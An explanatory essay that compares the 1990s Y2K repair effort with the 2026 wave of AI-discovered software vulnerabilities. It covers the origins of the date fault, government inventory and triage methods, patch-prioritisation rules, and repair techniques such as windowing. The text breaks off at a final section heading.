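# What Y2K remediation teaches about AI-driven mass code repair and judging averted disasters

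## Two repair problems: two-digit years in 2000 and AI-found flaws in 2026

The year-2000 problem (Y2K) arose because much software stored years as two digits and so could not distinguish 2000 from 1900. During the 1990s, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on remediation, which means finding and repairing the flaws, then testing and releasing the corrected software. Little failed on 1 January 2000, and people still dispute whether the threat was real.

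A second repair job of similar breadth began in 2026. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that companies and governments have been unable to keep up with the software flaws that AI systems have uncovered since April, and that a run of outages in November suggests some of the hurried fixes are breaking things. Commentators soon compared the situation to Y2K. Whether the comparison is a good one depends on how each problem works.

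### How a two-digit year goes wrong

In 1999, a program that stored years as two digits could correctly calculate the age of someone born in 1950 by subtracting 50 from 99 to get 49. In 2000, the same method subtracted 50 from 00 and gave minus 50 instead of 50. *New Initials, Old Issues*, by the historian Zachary Loeb (2026), uses this example and describes three possible results. The program might carry on unharmed, since many programs do nothing important with the date. It might accept the wrong number and write it into its records. Or it might stop. Loeb adds that it was nearly impossible to predict which of these would happen to a given system, so someone had to check it.

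Martyn Thomas, who led the international Y2K services of the consultancy Deloitte & Touche, explains in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that sorting and comparing dates go wrong in the same way. A program that checks whether a medicine has expired must work out which of two dates comes first, and 00 comes before 99. Such errors appeared even before 2000, whenever a program handled a date in 2000 or later. Thomas repeats a story from the late 1980s in which the stock system of the British retailer Marks & Spencer rejected a delivery of tinned meat because it read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900.

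Wrong data is hardest to catch when it looks plausible. *Computer-Related Risks* gives two cases. In 1992 Mary Bandar of Winona, Minnesota, was invited to kindergarten at the age of 104, because someone had searched a database for people born in 1988 and the software kept only the 88, which also matched 1888. An insurer's program tripled G. C. Blodgett's car premium when he turned 101, because it read his age as 1 and classed everyone under 20 as a teenager. An age of minus 50 would look odd to a clerk, but an age of 1 or 4 might not, and other programs may go on using it.

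Thomas reports that in mid-1997 Chrysler shut down its Sterling Heights assembly plant for a test and set the clocks there to 31 December 1999. The security system locked up and let nobody in or out, and the machines that recorded working hours also failed.

### Why programmers left out the century

Two-digit years made sense at first. The usual IBM punched card had 80 columns, each holding about one character, and the computer scientist Steven Bellovin recalls in Columbia Engineering's oral history of Y2K that people used all sorts of tricks to save space on it. Early computers kept the card's layout, and many early databases simply copied the cards. By then two more characters per record would have been affordable, Bellovin says, but nobody was planning that far ahead. Thomas also calls the decision sensible for the 1960s, when storage was very expensive. He thinks it survived partly for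 compatibility but mainly because programmers did not imagine that anyone would still be running their programs in 2000.

Cost cannot be the whole explanation, though. COBOL, the main language of business programming, allowed four-digit years. Robert Bemer, who designed the part of COBOL in which programmers declare the size of each data item, later said there would have been no cause for concern if they had written "PIC 9999" instead of "PIC 99". *The Origin of the Year 2000 Date Problem* (Kingsford and Dunn, 1999) traces the fault to the everyday Western habit of writing years with two digits, which is older than computers. This hypothesis is hard to test, but it fits the fact that the practice continued after storage became cheap.

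The practice then became part of official standards. Loeb recounts that in November 1968 the US National Bureau of Standards issued FIPS PUB 4, a federal standard for six-digit dates with two-digit years. Users could extend the year to four digits where their data covered more than one century. Taylor (1999), in *Y2K*, a short history in *Time* magazine, reports that the Bureau kept the two-digit year under pressure from the Pentagon. The 1971 American national standard, X3.30, used four-digit years by default but let users shorten them to two digits or even one.

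### Where the fault sat

Thomas ranked business programs and their stored data as the largest part of the problem, followed by clocks, including those in personal computers. The clock chip in many PCs updated only a two-digit year and left the century in a separate memory location, normally set to 19. On some machines, nothing changed it to 20. The operating system DOS accepted only dates from 1980 to 2099, so when it received 1900 it substituted a date in 1980. New files then carried old dates, so they appeared at the front of date-ordered lists and were left out of later processing. Many of these machines needed only one manual correction. But one version of the PC's start-up software reset the clock to 1994, and no program could override it, so the owner had to replace either that software or the computer.

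Embedded systems, the small computers inside equipment such as lifts, valves and production lines, were also a worry. Factory controllers mostly used two-digit years, and their programs often had no documentation. A British government report that Thomas cites estimated that the world had around 7 billion embedded systems in 1996. About 5 per cent failed compliance tests, but 50 to 80 per cent of the more sophisticated ones did. The failure of a small device could have large effects. Managers at Heathrow, for example, told Thomas that they would have to close the airport if its lifts failed.

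Repair teams also had to look for related date faults. Some programmers knew that century years are not leap years but had overlooked the exception for years divisible by 400, which made 2000 a leap year. Others had used the year 99 to mark the last record in a file, which would start causing errors in 1999 at the latest.

### From the first warning to midnight

Bemer wrote the earliest published warnings as well. In *What's the Date?* (1971), a short piece on the new date standards in the *Honeywell Computer Journal*, he advised that "extreme caution should be exercised in using these options for mechanical processing", referring to two-digit and one-digit years. He gave no reason, and the sentence is in a note near the end, where a reader could easily have missed it. In 1979 he wrote more plainly in the magazine *Interface Age* that, with the first two digits dropped, "the program may fail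 from ambiguity in the year 2000". Taylor reports that Bemer met with only derision and retired in 1982.

Peter de Jager, a Canadian programmer, noticed the fault in the late 1970s as a young computer operator at IBM. His manager told him it was 22 years away and somebody would fix it by then. According to his account in the Columbia Engineering history, he returned to it after an office system at his workplace malfunctioned on 1 January 1990 because it stored the year as a single digit. He set his own PC to a few minutes before midnight on 31 December 1999, switched it off, waited ten minutes and switched it on again. It showed the year 1984. In 1993 the trade magazine *Computerworld* published his article "Doomsday 2000", which forecast costs of billions of dollars and finally got the industry's attention.

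Many employers were slow to act on a problem their technicians had recognised. A British survey of 535 organisations in May 1995, quoted by Thomas, found that 70 per cent of IT managers were fully aware of the problem, compared with 15 per cent of senior managers, and that 8 per cent of organisations had carried out a full audit. The US House of Representatives held its first hearing on Y2K in 1996, a quarter of a century after Bemer's note. President Clinton set up the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion under John Koskinen in February 1998, less than two years before the deadline.

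The night itself was quiet. Ace Hardware, an American chain with shops around the world, heard from Saipan that a customer display was showing 1900. Because midnight came many hours earlier there, the company had time to send a fix to all its shops before the new year reached the United States.

### Flaws that AI finds

The flaws at issue in 2026 are vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use to do something the owner did not permit. To exploit a vulnerability is to use it in an attack, and the tool or code that does so is called an exploit. A patch is a change to existing software that corrects a flaw. For example, an AI model found a vulnerability, since patched, in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The flaw was in how wolfSSL handled certificates, the digital documents by which a website proves its identity. The model wrote an exploit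 that could forge these certificates, so an attacker could have run a fake bank website that looked legitimate.

That model was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), described it as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human steering. Because attackers could use the same skill as defenders, Anthropic kept the model from general release. Under Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. This was meant to let them find and repair flaws in their software before such models became common. Anthropic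 promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

The head start was short. OpenAI launched a similar programme for trusted partners on 7 May, according to Epoch AI's *Data on cyber vulnerabilities* (2026). In October Anthropic opened a wider scheme and moved the Glasswing members into it. Security professionals can apply to the scheme, which has three tiers of access.

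By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to the company's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company said progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. It had reported 530 such vulnerabilities to the maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers, and 75 of those flaws had patches. Maintainers customarily get 90 days to fix a flaw, and the count came early in that period, so it understates how many they would eventually fix. Still, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

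Publicly disclosed vulnerabilities receive a number in a common catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Hendrix and Faler report that the total for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the figure for all of 2025. Counts differ slightly between trackers. CVE.ICU showed 97,664 the next morning, against 48,150 for 2025 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*), while The Stack gives 48,185 for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck believes that researchers found most of this year's flaws with the help of AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*). Forecasters did not expect so many. FIRST, an association of security incident teams, predicted 59,427 in February and raised its forecast to about 66,000 in June (Salivio, 2026, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*).

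The number of catalogue entries only approximates the number of new discoveries. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, found that entries from the code-sharing platform GitHub rose from 785 in the first four months of 2025 to 4,313 in the same months of 2026, in part because GitHub was giving numbers to older advisories. This distorts the spring figures considerably, but the annual total less so. Total entries averaged about 5,000 a month through April, and must have averaged nearly 12,000 a month after that to reach CVE.ICU's figure for mid-November.

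The FIRST forecast attributes the rise to changes in how people find and report flaws, so the rise does not mean that programmers have become careless. Some of the flaws are very old. Mythos Preview found one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Such flaws closely resemble Y2K, because in both cases the fault had been in working software for decades before it came to matter.

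### What Dash and Loeb compared

Three days after Anthropic's announcement, the technology writer Anil Dash (2026) compared the situation to Y2K in *Y2K 2.0*, because organisations everywhere would have to rush to update their systems at once. But he added that this time nobody knows which systems have the fault or when the trouble will start. He bases his argument on shared code. Tens of millions of developers start projects with components from the internet, assuming that somebody else has checked them, and attackers can now examine the same components with the same kind of AI. Dash regards Y2K as a real danger that a mobilisation of experts averted, and he doubts that the United States could organise such an effort again.

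Loeb's essay of May 2026 is about dependence on technology and doesn't discuss AI-found flaws. The date standards of 1968 and 1971 were cheap, convenient choices that caused serious trouble thirty years later, and he wonders which of today's choices about AI will do the same. By the 1990s, even people who never touched a computer relied on the computers behind the power grid and the banks. People who refuse to use AI may soon depend on it in the same way. This is a fair reading of Y2K, but it bears on what societies should build. Dash's comparison concerns repair, and the two repair problems differ in more ways than the two he names.

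Y2K teams knew to look for mistakes about dates, which included even the leap-year and end-of-file faults. The flaw in OpenBSD let a stranger crash a machine by connecting to it, while the one in wolfSSL let an attacker forge certificates, so a search for one would not find the other. Y2K teams could also rehearse the event by changing a clock, as Chrysler and de Jager did. No such rehearsal exists for vulnerabilities in general. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

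The calendar also did not change in response to anything the repairers did. Some people feared attacks at the rollover, and Bellovin recalls that comments in an attack program's code pointed to a plan to flood websites with traffic at 11:59 pm on 31 December 1999. But that attack would have exploited the occasion rather than the two-digit year, whereas in 2026 attackers are the whole reason for the repair.

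Finally, the repairs reach users differently. In Bellovin's account of Y2K, every program and database needed its own analysis and fix, and much of that work fell to the organisation that ran the program. PC owners and buyers of factory equipment, however, depended on suppliers. A patch to a shared component protects people only once they install it, and Anthropic notes that this often takes a long time. Dash expects millions of devices will never get the update.

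| | Y2K | AI-found flaws in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Fixed: 1 January 2000, with some failures earlier | None |
| Fault | One kind: mishandled dates | Many kinds |
| Attacker | None needed | An attacker who exploits the flaw |
| Test | Turn a clock forward | No single test |
| Repair | Mostly in-house | Often passed down from a maintainer or vendor to millions of users |

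## Listing systems and deciding what to fix first

An organisation with thousands of faulty systems cannot repair them all at once, so it needs triage, which means ranking systems or flaws so that repair effort goes first where it prevents the most harm. Y2K teams in the US government had a sound written method for triage but still made serious mistakes, some of which organisations could easily repeat with flaws found by AI.

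### The General Accounting Office's guide

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for the US Congress, published the method in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (September 1997), which divides a Y2K programme into five phases. In the awareness phase, managers learn what the problem is and the agency appoints someone to run the programme. In assessment, the agency lists and ranks its systems. In renovation, staff convert, replace or retire them. In validation, staff test the systems, which the GAO thought might take over a year and more than half of the budget. In implementation, the agency puts the repaired systems into service.

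Renovation had to end by mid-1998 because testing would take so long. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, wanted assessment finished by June 1997. At the end of August, 12 of the 24 largest departments and agencies had still not finished, and those 12 accounted for about 70 per cent of the expected federal cost.

During assessment in the GAO's method, an agency first identifies its core areas of business and judges how badly a date failure would damage each. It then lists its systems and links each one to the area it serves. The inventory also records each system's owner, its hardware and programming languages, its connections to other systems, and whether the agency still has the source code, the version of a program that people can read and edit. It should include equipment that the computer department does not manage, such as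 telephone exchanges and building controls.

After listing its systems, an organisation sorts them by importance. The GAO said agencies must convert or replace mission-critical systems, whose failure would stop an organisation from doing its essential work. They should also convert or replace systems that support important functions, while systems with marginal functions could wait. The GAO recommended setting the order of work by both business impact and expected date of failure. A program that works with dates years ahead fails early, so it may need repair before a more important one that handles only today's date.

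For each system, the agency can then convert the existing program, replace it with a new one, or retire it. The inventory is enough to decide some cases, because programmers can hardly convert a program whose source code is missing, and nobody needs to repair an obsolete one. The GAO also told agencies to identify whatever they could not convert in the time left.

Even a correctly repaired system can take in wrong dates from elsewhere. The GAO therefore wanted agencies to map their links with other organisations, notify every partner, and plan for a partner that sent bad data or none. Where date formats differed, the agency would need a bridge (a program that translates between two-digit and four-digit years) or a filter to keep out bad dates.

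### Social Security's list

The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, served more than 50 million people in the 1990s. It encountered the Y2K problem in 1989, when one of its systems had trouble projecting dates past 1999. GAO's *Social Security Administration* (1997) describes the agency's progress eight years later. The agency counted software as mission-critical if it directly or indirectly affected a core process, such as issuing the monthly cheques. Its central mainframes ran about 34 million lines of code in 24,000 modules, which officials believed made up about 95 per cent of its mission-critical software. Staff had already repaired almost 80 per cent of the modules and checked that they still worked as before.

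But the agency's first assessment had left out the 54 state offices that decide whether applicants are medically eligible for disability benefits. The country's disability offices processed more than two million initial claims in the 1996 fiscal year, and the agency agreed that their systems were mission-critical. Two contractors had supplied the software for 42 of the 54 offices, but each state had altered its copy, so there were in effect 42 different systems to assess, with about 33 million lines of code in total. The other 12 offices worked by hand or had written their own programs, and one of them had about 600,000 lines to review.

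Measured by lines of code, the mainframes held about half of the mission-critical software, so the estimate of 95 per cent was badly wrong. The agency probably made this mistake because it gave priority to the systems its own Office of Systems had developed and ran. If it had followed a disability claim from start to finish, it would have come to a state office almost immediately.

Social Security did better with its data partners. It exchanged more than 6,700 files with outside organisations, including the tax service, state governments and thousands of businesses. It started writing to them in 1995 and kept a database of their progress. It gave priority to about 100 files that affected its ability to pay benefits. It also planned to compare incoming data with records it knew to be correct, since a date can be in the right format and still be wrong.

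Work on the state systems began in December 1996. According to GAO's *Social Security Administration* (2000), the agency finished all its critical tasks before the rollover and had only minor problems. Its early start gave it time to correct a large omission. An agency that made the same mistake in 1997 would have had much less time to fix it.

### How the lists went wrong

John Koskinen, who led the President's Council, said that no federal agency had a complete inventory of its information technology before Y2K (GAO, *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, 2000). In January 1998, the Federal Aviation Administration still had an incomplete list of its mission-critical systems. The Defense Department had not even clearly defined what counted as one system. Its branches used different definitions, and GAO found that its count of systems kept changing and remained unreliable.

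The mission-critical label also covered too many systems to help agencies decide which to repair next. In *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, his testimony to Congress for the GAO, Willemssen (1998) said that agencies had not always identified their most critical operations before applying the label. In May 1998 the 24 largest departments and agencies had 7,336 mission-critical systems, of which about 40 per cent were ready. Canada, by contrast, had chosen 48 national priorities in areas such as food production and income security.

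The GAO wanted agencies to reassess their priorities immediately, because otherwise they might discover too late that they could not finish the most important systems. Route Fifty's *GAO* (1998) reports that Koskinen disagreed. He expected further ranking to become necessary, but for the time being he wanted agencies to work on all their mission-critical systems. In Nextgov's *Feds not IDing key systems for Y2K fixes, GAO says* (1998), Bruce Webster, who chaired a Y2K group in Washington, gave another reason for ranking. He said that even an agency that meant to fix everything had to know its priorities before it could plan for failures.

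In March 1999 OMB named 42 federal programmes with a high impact on the public, including food stamps and Medicare, and gave each a lead agency. This was close to the list the GAO had wanted a year earlier. By December, OMB reported that 99.9 per cent of mission-critical systems were ready, so agencies never faced the forced choice that had worried the GAO. Koskinen's approach worked, although the list was much shorter by then.

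Shrinking that list was controversial at the time. Allbritton (1999), in *No. of Y2K 'Critical' Systems Drops*, an Associated Press story, used GAO figures to show the effect on reported readiness. Agencies had listed 9,100 mission-critical systems in August 1997, and by March 1999 they had dropped or redefined 3,323 of them. The government said that about 79 per cent of its mission-critical systems were ready, but the figure would have been 55.6 per cent without the changes to the list.

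The Department of Housing and Urban Development cut its list from 231 systems to 62, and its success rate rose from 22 per cent to 73 per cent. These rates imply that the number of ready systems fell slightly, from about 51 to about 45.

The lists could have shrunk without anyone cheating, because the GAO's method told agencies to retire systems they did not need. Housing and Urban Development had phased out one of its data systems and replaced another. The Agriculture Department, whose list fell from 1,239 to 353, said most of the original entries were separate programs that it had since combined. Koskinen said the shorter lists showed that agencies were taking the work seriously, according to Government Executive's *Almost all agency systems meet Y2K deadline* (1999). The staff director of the House subcommittee on Y2K said the subcommittee had looked into the matter with the GAO and found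 no evidence of manipulation.

Robert Alloway, who had worked on Y2K for a congressional committee, thought that about 500 of the dropped systems had never belonged on the list. He suspected that agencies had moved many of the others down a class so that nobody would watch them. Outsiders could not tell whether he was right, because many agencies refused to explain their changes. Ed Yardeni, an economist at Deutsche Bank, wanted to forbid any changes to the list as the deadline approached, but that would have kept systems on it that were listed by mistake. Publishing results against both the original and revised lists, with a reason for each removal, would have been enough.

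Almost everywhere, organisations paid too little attention to the partners they exchanged data with. Federal agencies told the GAO that their mission-critical systems had almost 500,000 data exchanges with other organisations. Willemssen reported that in early 1998 about half of the agencies had not finished assessing their exchanges, and almost half had reached agreement with partners on 10 per cent or fewer. Of 39 state-level organisations that answered a survey, 15 could not say how many exchanges they had or how many they had assessed.

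Some of this neglect showed up after the rollover. By mid-February 2000, contractors for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099. These came from 872 senders, most of them health providers that had not upgraded their systems. The contractors returned the claims, so the damage was mainly delay and extra work.

### Ranking flaws that AI finds

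An inventory is still the first step in 2026 because, as the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Are You Ready for the Patch Wave* puts it, "You cannot patch systems that you do not know exist." Maintainers then have to decide which reported flaws to repair, and the organisations that run the software have to decide which of the resulting patches to install first.

In 2025, an AI-written report to an open-source project was quite likely to be worthless. Aas (2026), a co-founder of the free certificate service Let's Encrypt, says that a report now probably describes a real bug. False reports still arrive, but they are no longer the main difficulty. Duplicates may be a growing problem, since people who run similar models on the same public code are likely to find some of the same flaws. A maintainer who merges duplicate reports before investigating them avoids studying the same flaw several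 times.

Aas finds that AI reports still commonly misjudge how severe a flaw is or whether an attacker could exploit it. One probable reason is that both depend on how people use the software, which the code does not always show. For example, a flaw in a video decoder is far more dangerous on a website that accepts uploads from strangers than on a machine that only plays its owner's recordings, where an attacker has no easy way to get a harmful file to the decoder. A maintainer who sorts reports by their stated severity may therefore fix less serious flaws first.

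Aas also recommends that developers search for variants of a flaw before they release its patch. Attackers can study the patch to learn what the mistake was, then look for it elsewhere in the program. Maintainers should therefore group related findings and repair them together, even when some look minor.

### Advice from the NCSC and CISA

In May 2026 Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave". He expected AI to uncover many hidden flaws in quick succession and force companies and governments to update fast, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. The NCSC favours updating by default, with exceptions for safety-critical systems, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. Updating by default removes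 much of the need for triage, at least for ordinary computers that can update themselves.

The NCSC recommends starting with internet-facing systems, then moving to internal infrastructure and critical security equipment, according to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC warns AI could expose software vulnerabilities at scale*. Organisations should replace technology that its supplier no longer supports, because it will not receive patches. The GAO gave similar advice about programs without source code.

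The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) went further and set deadlines. Its directive of 10 June 2026 is binding on civilian federal agencies. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) makes the urgency of each patch depend on four questions:

- Can the public reach the affected system?
- Is the flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have already used?
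- Could an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* defines total control as the attacker's ability to make the software do anything or to read all the information on the system. The OpenBSD flaw that let a stranger crash a machine would presumably count as partial control.

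The most urgent case is an exposed system with a flaw that attackers already exploit, can exploit automatically and can use to take full control. Federal civilian agencies must repair such flaws within three days, according to Smith (2026), in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. CISA gave them 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to prepare for the new deadlines. Few flaws should need repair within three days. *With AI threats, CISA offers agencies guidelines for patching software vulnerabilities* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026) reports that when CISA analysed one agency's systems, only 1 per cent of the vulnerabilities fell into the most urgent class, and most patches could wait for the next system upgrade. In certain cases agencies must also check whether an attacker got in before the patch, since patching does not usually remove an intruder.

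CISA's rules leave less room for disputes over labels than the Y2K lists did. CISA publishes the answers to three of the questions for every catalogued flaw, so an agency cannot improve its figures by reclassifying flaws. Only the agency can determine which of its systems are exposed, but CISA (2026) requires it to allow regular scans and to confirm its list of internet addresses every quarter. An agency that forgets a system, as Social Security did, will still get its exposure wrong.

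There are two weaknesses, however. First, none of the four questions concerns what a system is for. Two exposed servers with the same flaw get the same deadline, even if one is used to pay pensions and the other holds a staff newsletter, whereas the GAO put business impact first. Second, a flaw enters the exploited list only after someone has used it in an attack, so the list is good evidence about old flaws but can hardly help with one that a researcher's AI model found last week.

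### When minor flaws combine

Attackers often use one flaw to reach another. Securin, which sells vulnerability rankings, gives an example in *SSVC Just Got Teeth* with two flaws that are not on the exploited list. One is in an IBM web server at the edge of a network, and the other is in Kerberos, which Windows networks use to check who a user is. Under CISA's rules an agency could defer fixing either flaw, but an attacker who has both can enter through the web server and take over the Windows network behind it.

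The internal flaw gets a low rank because outsiders cannot reach it, but that holds only until someone breaches the edge of the network. Ranking flaws separately misses how one can expose another. Securin has a commercial interest in pointing this out, but the argument is sound and does not depend on its product.

The Defense Department faced a related difficulty in Y2K, because a single failed system could make a whole mission fail. For each primary mission, it traced the path that information took, which it called a "thin line", and tested all the systems on that path together. A security team could similarly trace the routes an attacker could take from the internet to its most important systems, and give higher priority to any flaw that would let the attacker advance along one of them. This takes more work than sorting a list, and it again requires a good inventory.

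### An illustrative queue

A made-up example shows how much the ranking matters. Suppose a team has 1,000 findings and can repair 40 a week, so clearing the list takes 25 weeks. Attackers will eventually exploit 14 of the findings, but nobody knows which.

Now suppose a good ranking places 80 per cent of the 14 dangerous flaws among the first 200 findings. After five weeks the team has repaired those 200, including about 11 of the 14. If it had picked 200 findings at random, it would have repaired about 3. A poor ranking can be worse than random choice. For example, if the team trusted severity ratings that exaggerated flaws in code no attacker can reach, the first 200 findings might include only 10 per cent of the dangerous flaws.

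| Order of repair | Dangerous flaws repaired after 5 weeks | Still open | Average wait for a dangerous flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good ranking (80% in the first 200) | 11 | 3 | 5 weeks |
| Drawing lots (20%) | 3 | 11 | 12.5 weeks |
| Poor ranking (10%) | 1 | 13 | 14 weeks |

The average waits assume that the dangerous flaws are spread evenly within the first 200 findings and within the other 800.

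In all three cases the team has cleared 20 per cent of its list after five weeks, so a manager who sees only that figure cannot tell a good ranking from a bad one. To check the ranking, the team could properly investigate a random sample of the low-ranked findings every week. If serious flaws keep turning up in the sample, the ranking is poor.

Even the good ranking leaves 3 dangerous flaws somewhere among 800 findings, which would take another 20 weeks to work through. The example also assumes that no new findings arrive. If 60 arrived every week, the backlog would grow by 20 a week, and the team might never reach the flaws at the bottom.

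## Choosing the kind of repair

After a Y2K team had ranked its systems by priority, it still had to decide how to repair each one. The most thorough repair was often too slow, and most of the quick ones left a fault that would come back.

### Expansion and windowing

Date expansion converts stored dates, and the programs that use them, to four-digit years. The repair lasts until the year 9999. Most of the work comes from changing the data. In a file with a fixed layout, adding two digits to a date shifts everything after it, so even a program that ignores the date has to change if it reads that file. GAO warned that large databases would take a long time to convert, and agencies had to convert their archives and backups too.

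Windowing leaves two-digit years in the stored data and has the program infer the century from a chosen pivot year. With a pivot of 30, the program reads any year below 30 as 20xx and any other year as 19xx. This takes a few lines of code wherever a program reads a date. O'Gara (2020) quotes a *New Scientist* estimate that 80 per cent of the computers repaired in 1999 used windowing.

Windowing works well when all the dates are close together. Thomas describes start-up software for PCs that set the century to 20 if the year was between 00 and 79, and otherwise to 19. Since DOS did not accept dates before 1980, this window excludes no valid dates and will work until the end of 2079.

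The dates in a person's life are harder to fit into a window. Suppose an insurer stores a customer's birth year, 1925, as 25 and the last year of the policy, 2005, as 05. The customer will be 80 when the policy ends, but an unrepaired program subtracts 25 from 5 and gets an age of minus 20. A window with a pivot of 30 correctly turns 05 into 2005, but it also turns 25 into 2025, so the age is still minus 20.

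With date expansion, someone also has to decide which century a year stored as 25 belongs to. But they decide only once and can check the answer against the rest of the record, whereas a windowed program infers the century every time it reads the date.

The insurer could instead use a different window for each kind of date. Nobody has a birth date in the future, so the program can assume that a birth year falls within the hundred years ending with the current one. This is a sliding window, because the pivot moves forward every year. In 2005 the window runs from 1906 to 2005, so 25 means 1925. In 2025 it runs from 1926 to 2025, so 25 means 2025, and the program treats a customer born in 1925 as a newborn.

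A sliding window never expires, but old records can drop out of it. If a program allows dates from 50 years back to 49 years ahead, it reads the two-digit year 50 as 1950 in 2000 and as 2050 in 2001. Sliding windows are therefore better for current business than for archives.

Any kind of windowing also requires programs that share data to use the same pivot. A program with a pivot of 30 reads 35 as 1935, while one with a pivot of 40 reads it as 2035, and neither reports an error.

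### Shifting dates by 28 years

Another technique was to subtract 28 from every year before the program received it and add 28 to the years in its output. The calendar repeats every 28 years, at least between 1901 and 2099, because 28 years with 7 leap days last exactly 1,461 weeks. For example, 1 January was a Saturday in both 1972 and 2000.

Setting the clock back to 1972, when dates fell on the same weekdays as in 2000, suited equipment whose program nobody could change but whose clock an operator could set. One example is a heating controller that only has to distinguish weekdays from weekends. This repair would not work on a PC running DOS, which did not accept 1972 as a year. It would also give the wrong date for Easter, which depends on the moon.

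Ages and durations are correct because both dates move by the same amount, but only if both years lie between 1928 and 2027. The customer born in 1925 is just outside that range. In 2028 the shifted year becomes 00 and the original fault returns.

| Repair | Program reads birth year 25 as | Program reads policy year 05 as | Age when the policy ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 05 | −20 |
| Date expansion | 1925 | 2005 | 80 |
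| One window, pivot 30 | 2025 | 2005 | −20 |
| Sliding window for births, pivot 30 for policies | 1925 (until 2024) | 2005 | 80 |
| 28-year shift | 97 | 77 | −20 |

### Replacing a system, retiring it or waiting for it to fail

Replacing a system spared a team from having to understand its old code, but made the team dependent on other people's schedules. GAO expected that some Year 2000-compliant databases and operating systems would not be available until late 1998 or early 1999, and that some replacement systems would not be ready for testing until late 1999. If a replacement arrived too late, the organisation still had the old, unrepaired system. Suppliers also had a financial interest in recommending replacement. Thomas reports that some refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, forcing customers into unnecessary upgrades.

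Retirement was the cheapest option for a system that nobody needed. If a new system was taking over the work, GAO advised agencies not to retire the old one until the new one had passed its final tests.

Fix on failure means repairing a system only if it fails. It makes sense when someone will notice the failure quickly, the failure does little damage, and the repair is easy, as with a shop display that shows the year as 1900. The economist John Quiggin argues that fix on failure should have been the general policy.

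A case in Thomas's lecture shows why this was tempting. The food company Kraft tested 832 factory controllers and found that 83 used dates, but only about 3 of those had a Y2K fault. However, a faulty controller could leave food undercooked, and Kraft would have to destroy any food it was unsure about.

He also quotes a report about an aluminium plant whose control software subtracted the number of days already counted from 366. On 31 December 1996, the last day of a leap year, the result was 0, which the software could not handle. The system shut down, which damaged equipment and delayed production. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its operators heard about the failure in time and switched to manual control. Waiting for failures is safer for those who can learn from earlier failures elsewhere, but the year 2000 reached every time zone within about a day, so even the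 last countries had little time to learn from the first.

### The failures of January 2020

Many teams chose a pivot of 20, so their programs would read 2020 as 1920. An anonymous IT professional told Computer Weekly that this was a common choice for old mainframe programs, and that big banks and other large organisations still use a lot of that code.

The best-documented failure was in Splunk, a program companies use to search the records their computers produce. Splunk's *Timestamp recognition of dates with two-digit years fails beginning January 1, 2020* explains that the software recognised two-digit years only up to 19. From 1 January, unpatched copies could put the wrong date on incoming data, which led to wrong search results and could affect how long the software kept the data. Customers could not correct the dates afterwards, so they had to patch the software and load the data again.

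This file worked like a window, though Splunk does not say that it began as a Y2K repair. The old version accepted two-digit years beginning with 9, 0 or 1, and the corrected version also accepts those beginning with 2. The fault will return on 1 January 2030 unless someone changes the file again.

Microsoft's old calendar program Schedule+ 1.0 definitely used a window, from 1920 to 2019, and its users could not set a later date. The evidence is weaker for most of the other failures blamed on windowing. For example, Britain's vehicle licensing agency sent a letter dated 1920. The Register's *Y2K quick-fix crick?* (2020) suggests windowing was the cause, which would fit the date, but the agency called the error a printing blip. ITPro's *Home Office glitch sees Y2K bug strike 20 years later* links windowing to a fault at the Home Office and to New York's parking meters, which stopped accepting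 credit cards.

The parking meters, probably the best-known example, don't seem to involve windowing. According to CBS News' *Parking Meters Across NYC Not Accepting Credit Cards*, the city said the software had an end date of 1 January 2020 that the vendor had never updated. The manufacturer blamed an anti-fraud setting in a statement included in NYC DOT's *DOT Issues Update on Credit Card Payment Outage at Municipal Parking Meters* (2020). Neither explanation involves the wrong century, and Ducklin, in *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?*, also doubted that this was a Y2K fault.

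In Poland, cash registers made by Novitus failed to roll over to 2020. The company reported a clock error and could not repair the registers remotely, according to Gut and Niemiec's *Gigantyczna awaria kas fiskalnych w całej Polsce*. Whatever the cause, technicians had to work on each machine, just as New York's crews had to reconfigure about 14,000 meters. A postponed date fault can be just as expensive if it affects equipment that must be repaired one machine at a time.

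A twenty-year window is a good repair for a system with five years left to run. The media scholar Dylan Mulvin, whom O'Gara quotes, was too harsh when he called windowing "the worst of all possible solutions" because it put the problem off. Windowing becomes a bad repair when the owner keeps the system and forgets the pivot. IBM avoided this with its IBM i operating system, which reads two-digit years as 1940 to 2039. In 2022 it added the option of using 1970 to 2069.

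### The choices for AI-found flaws

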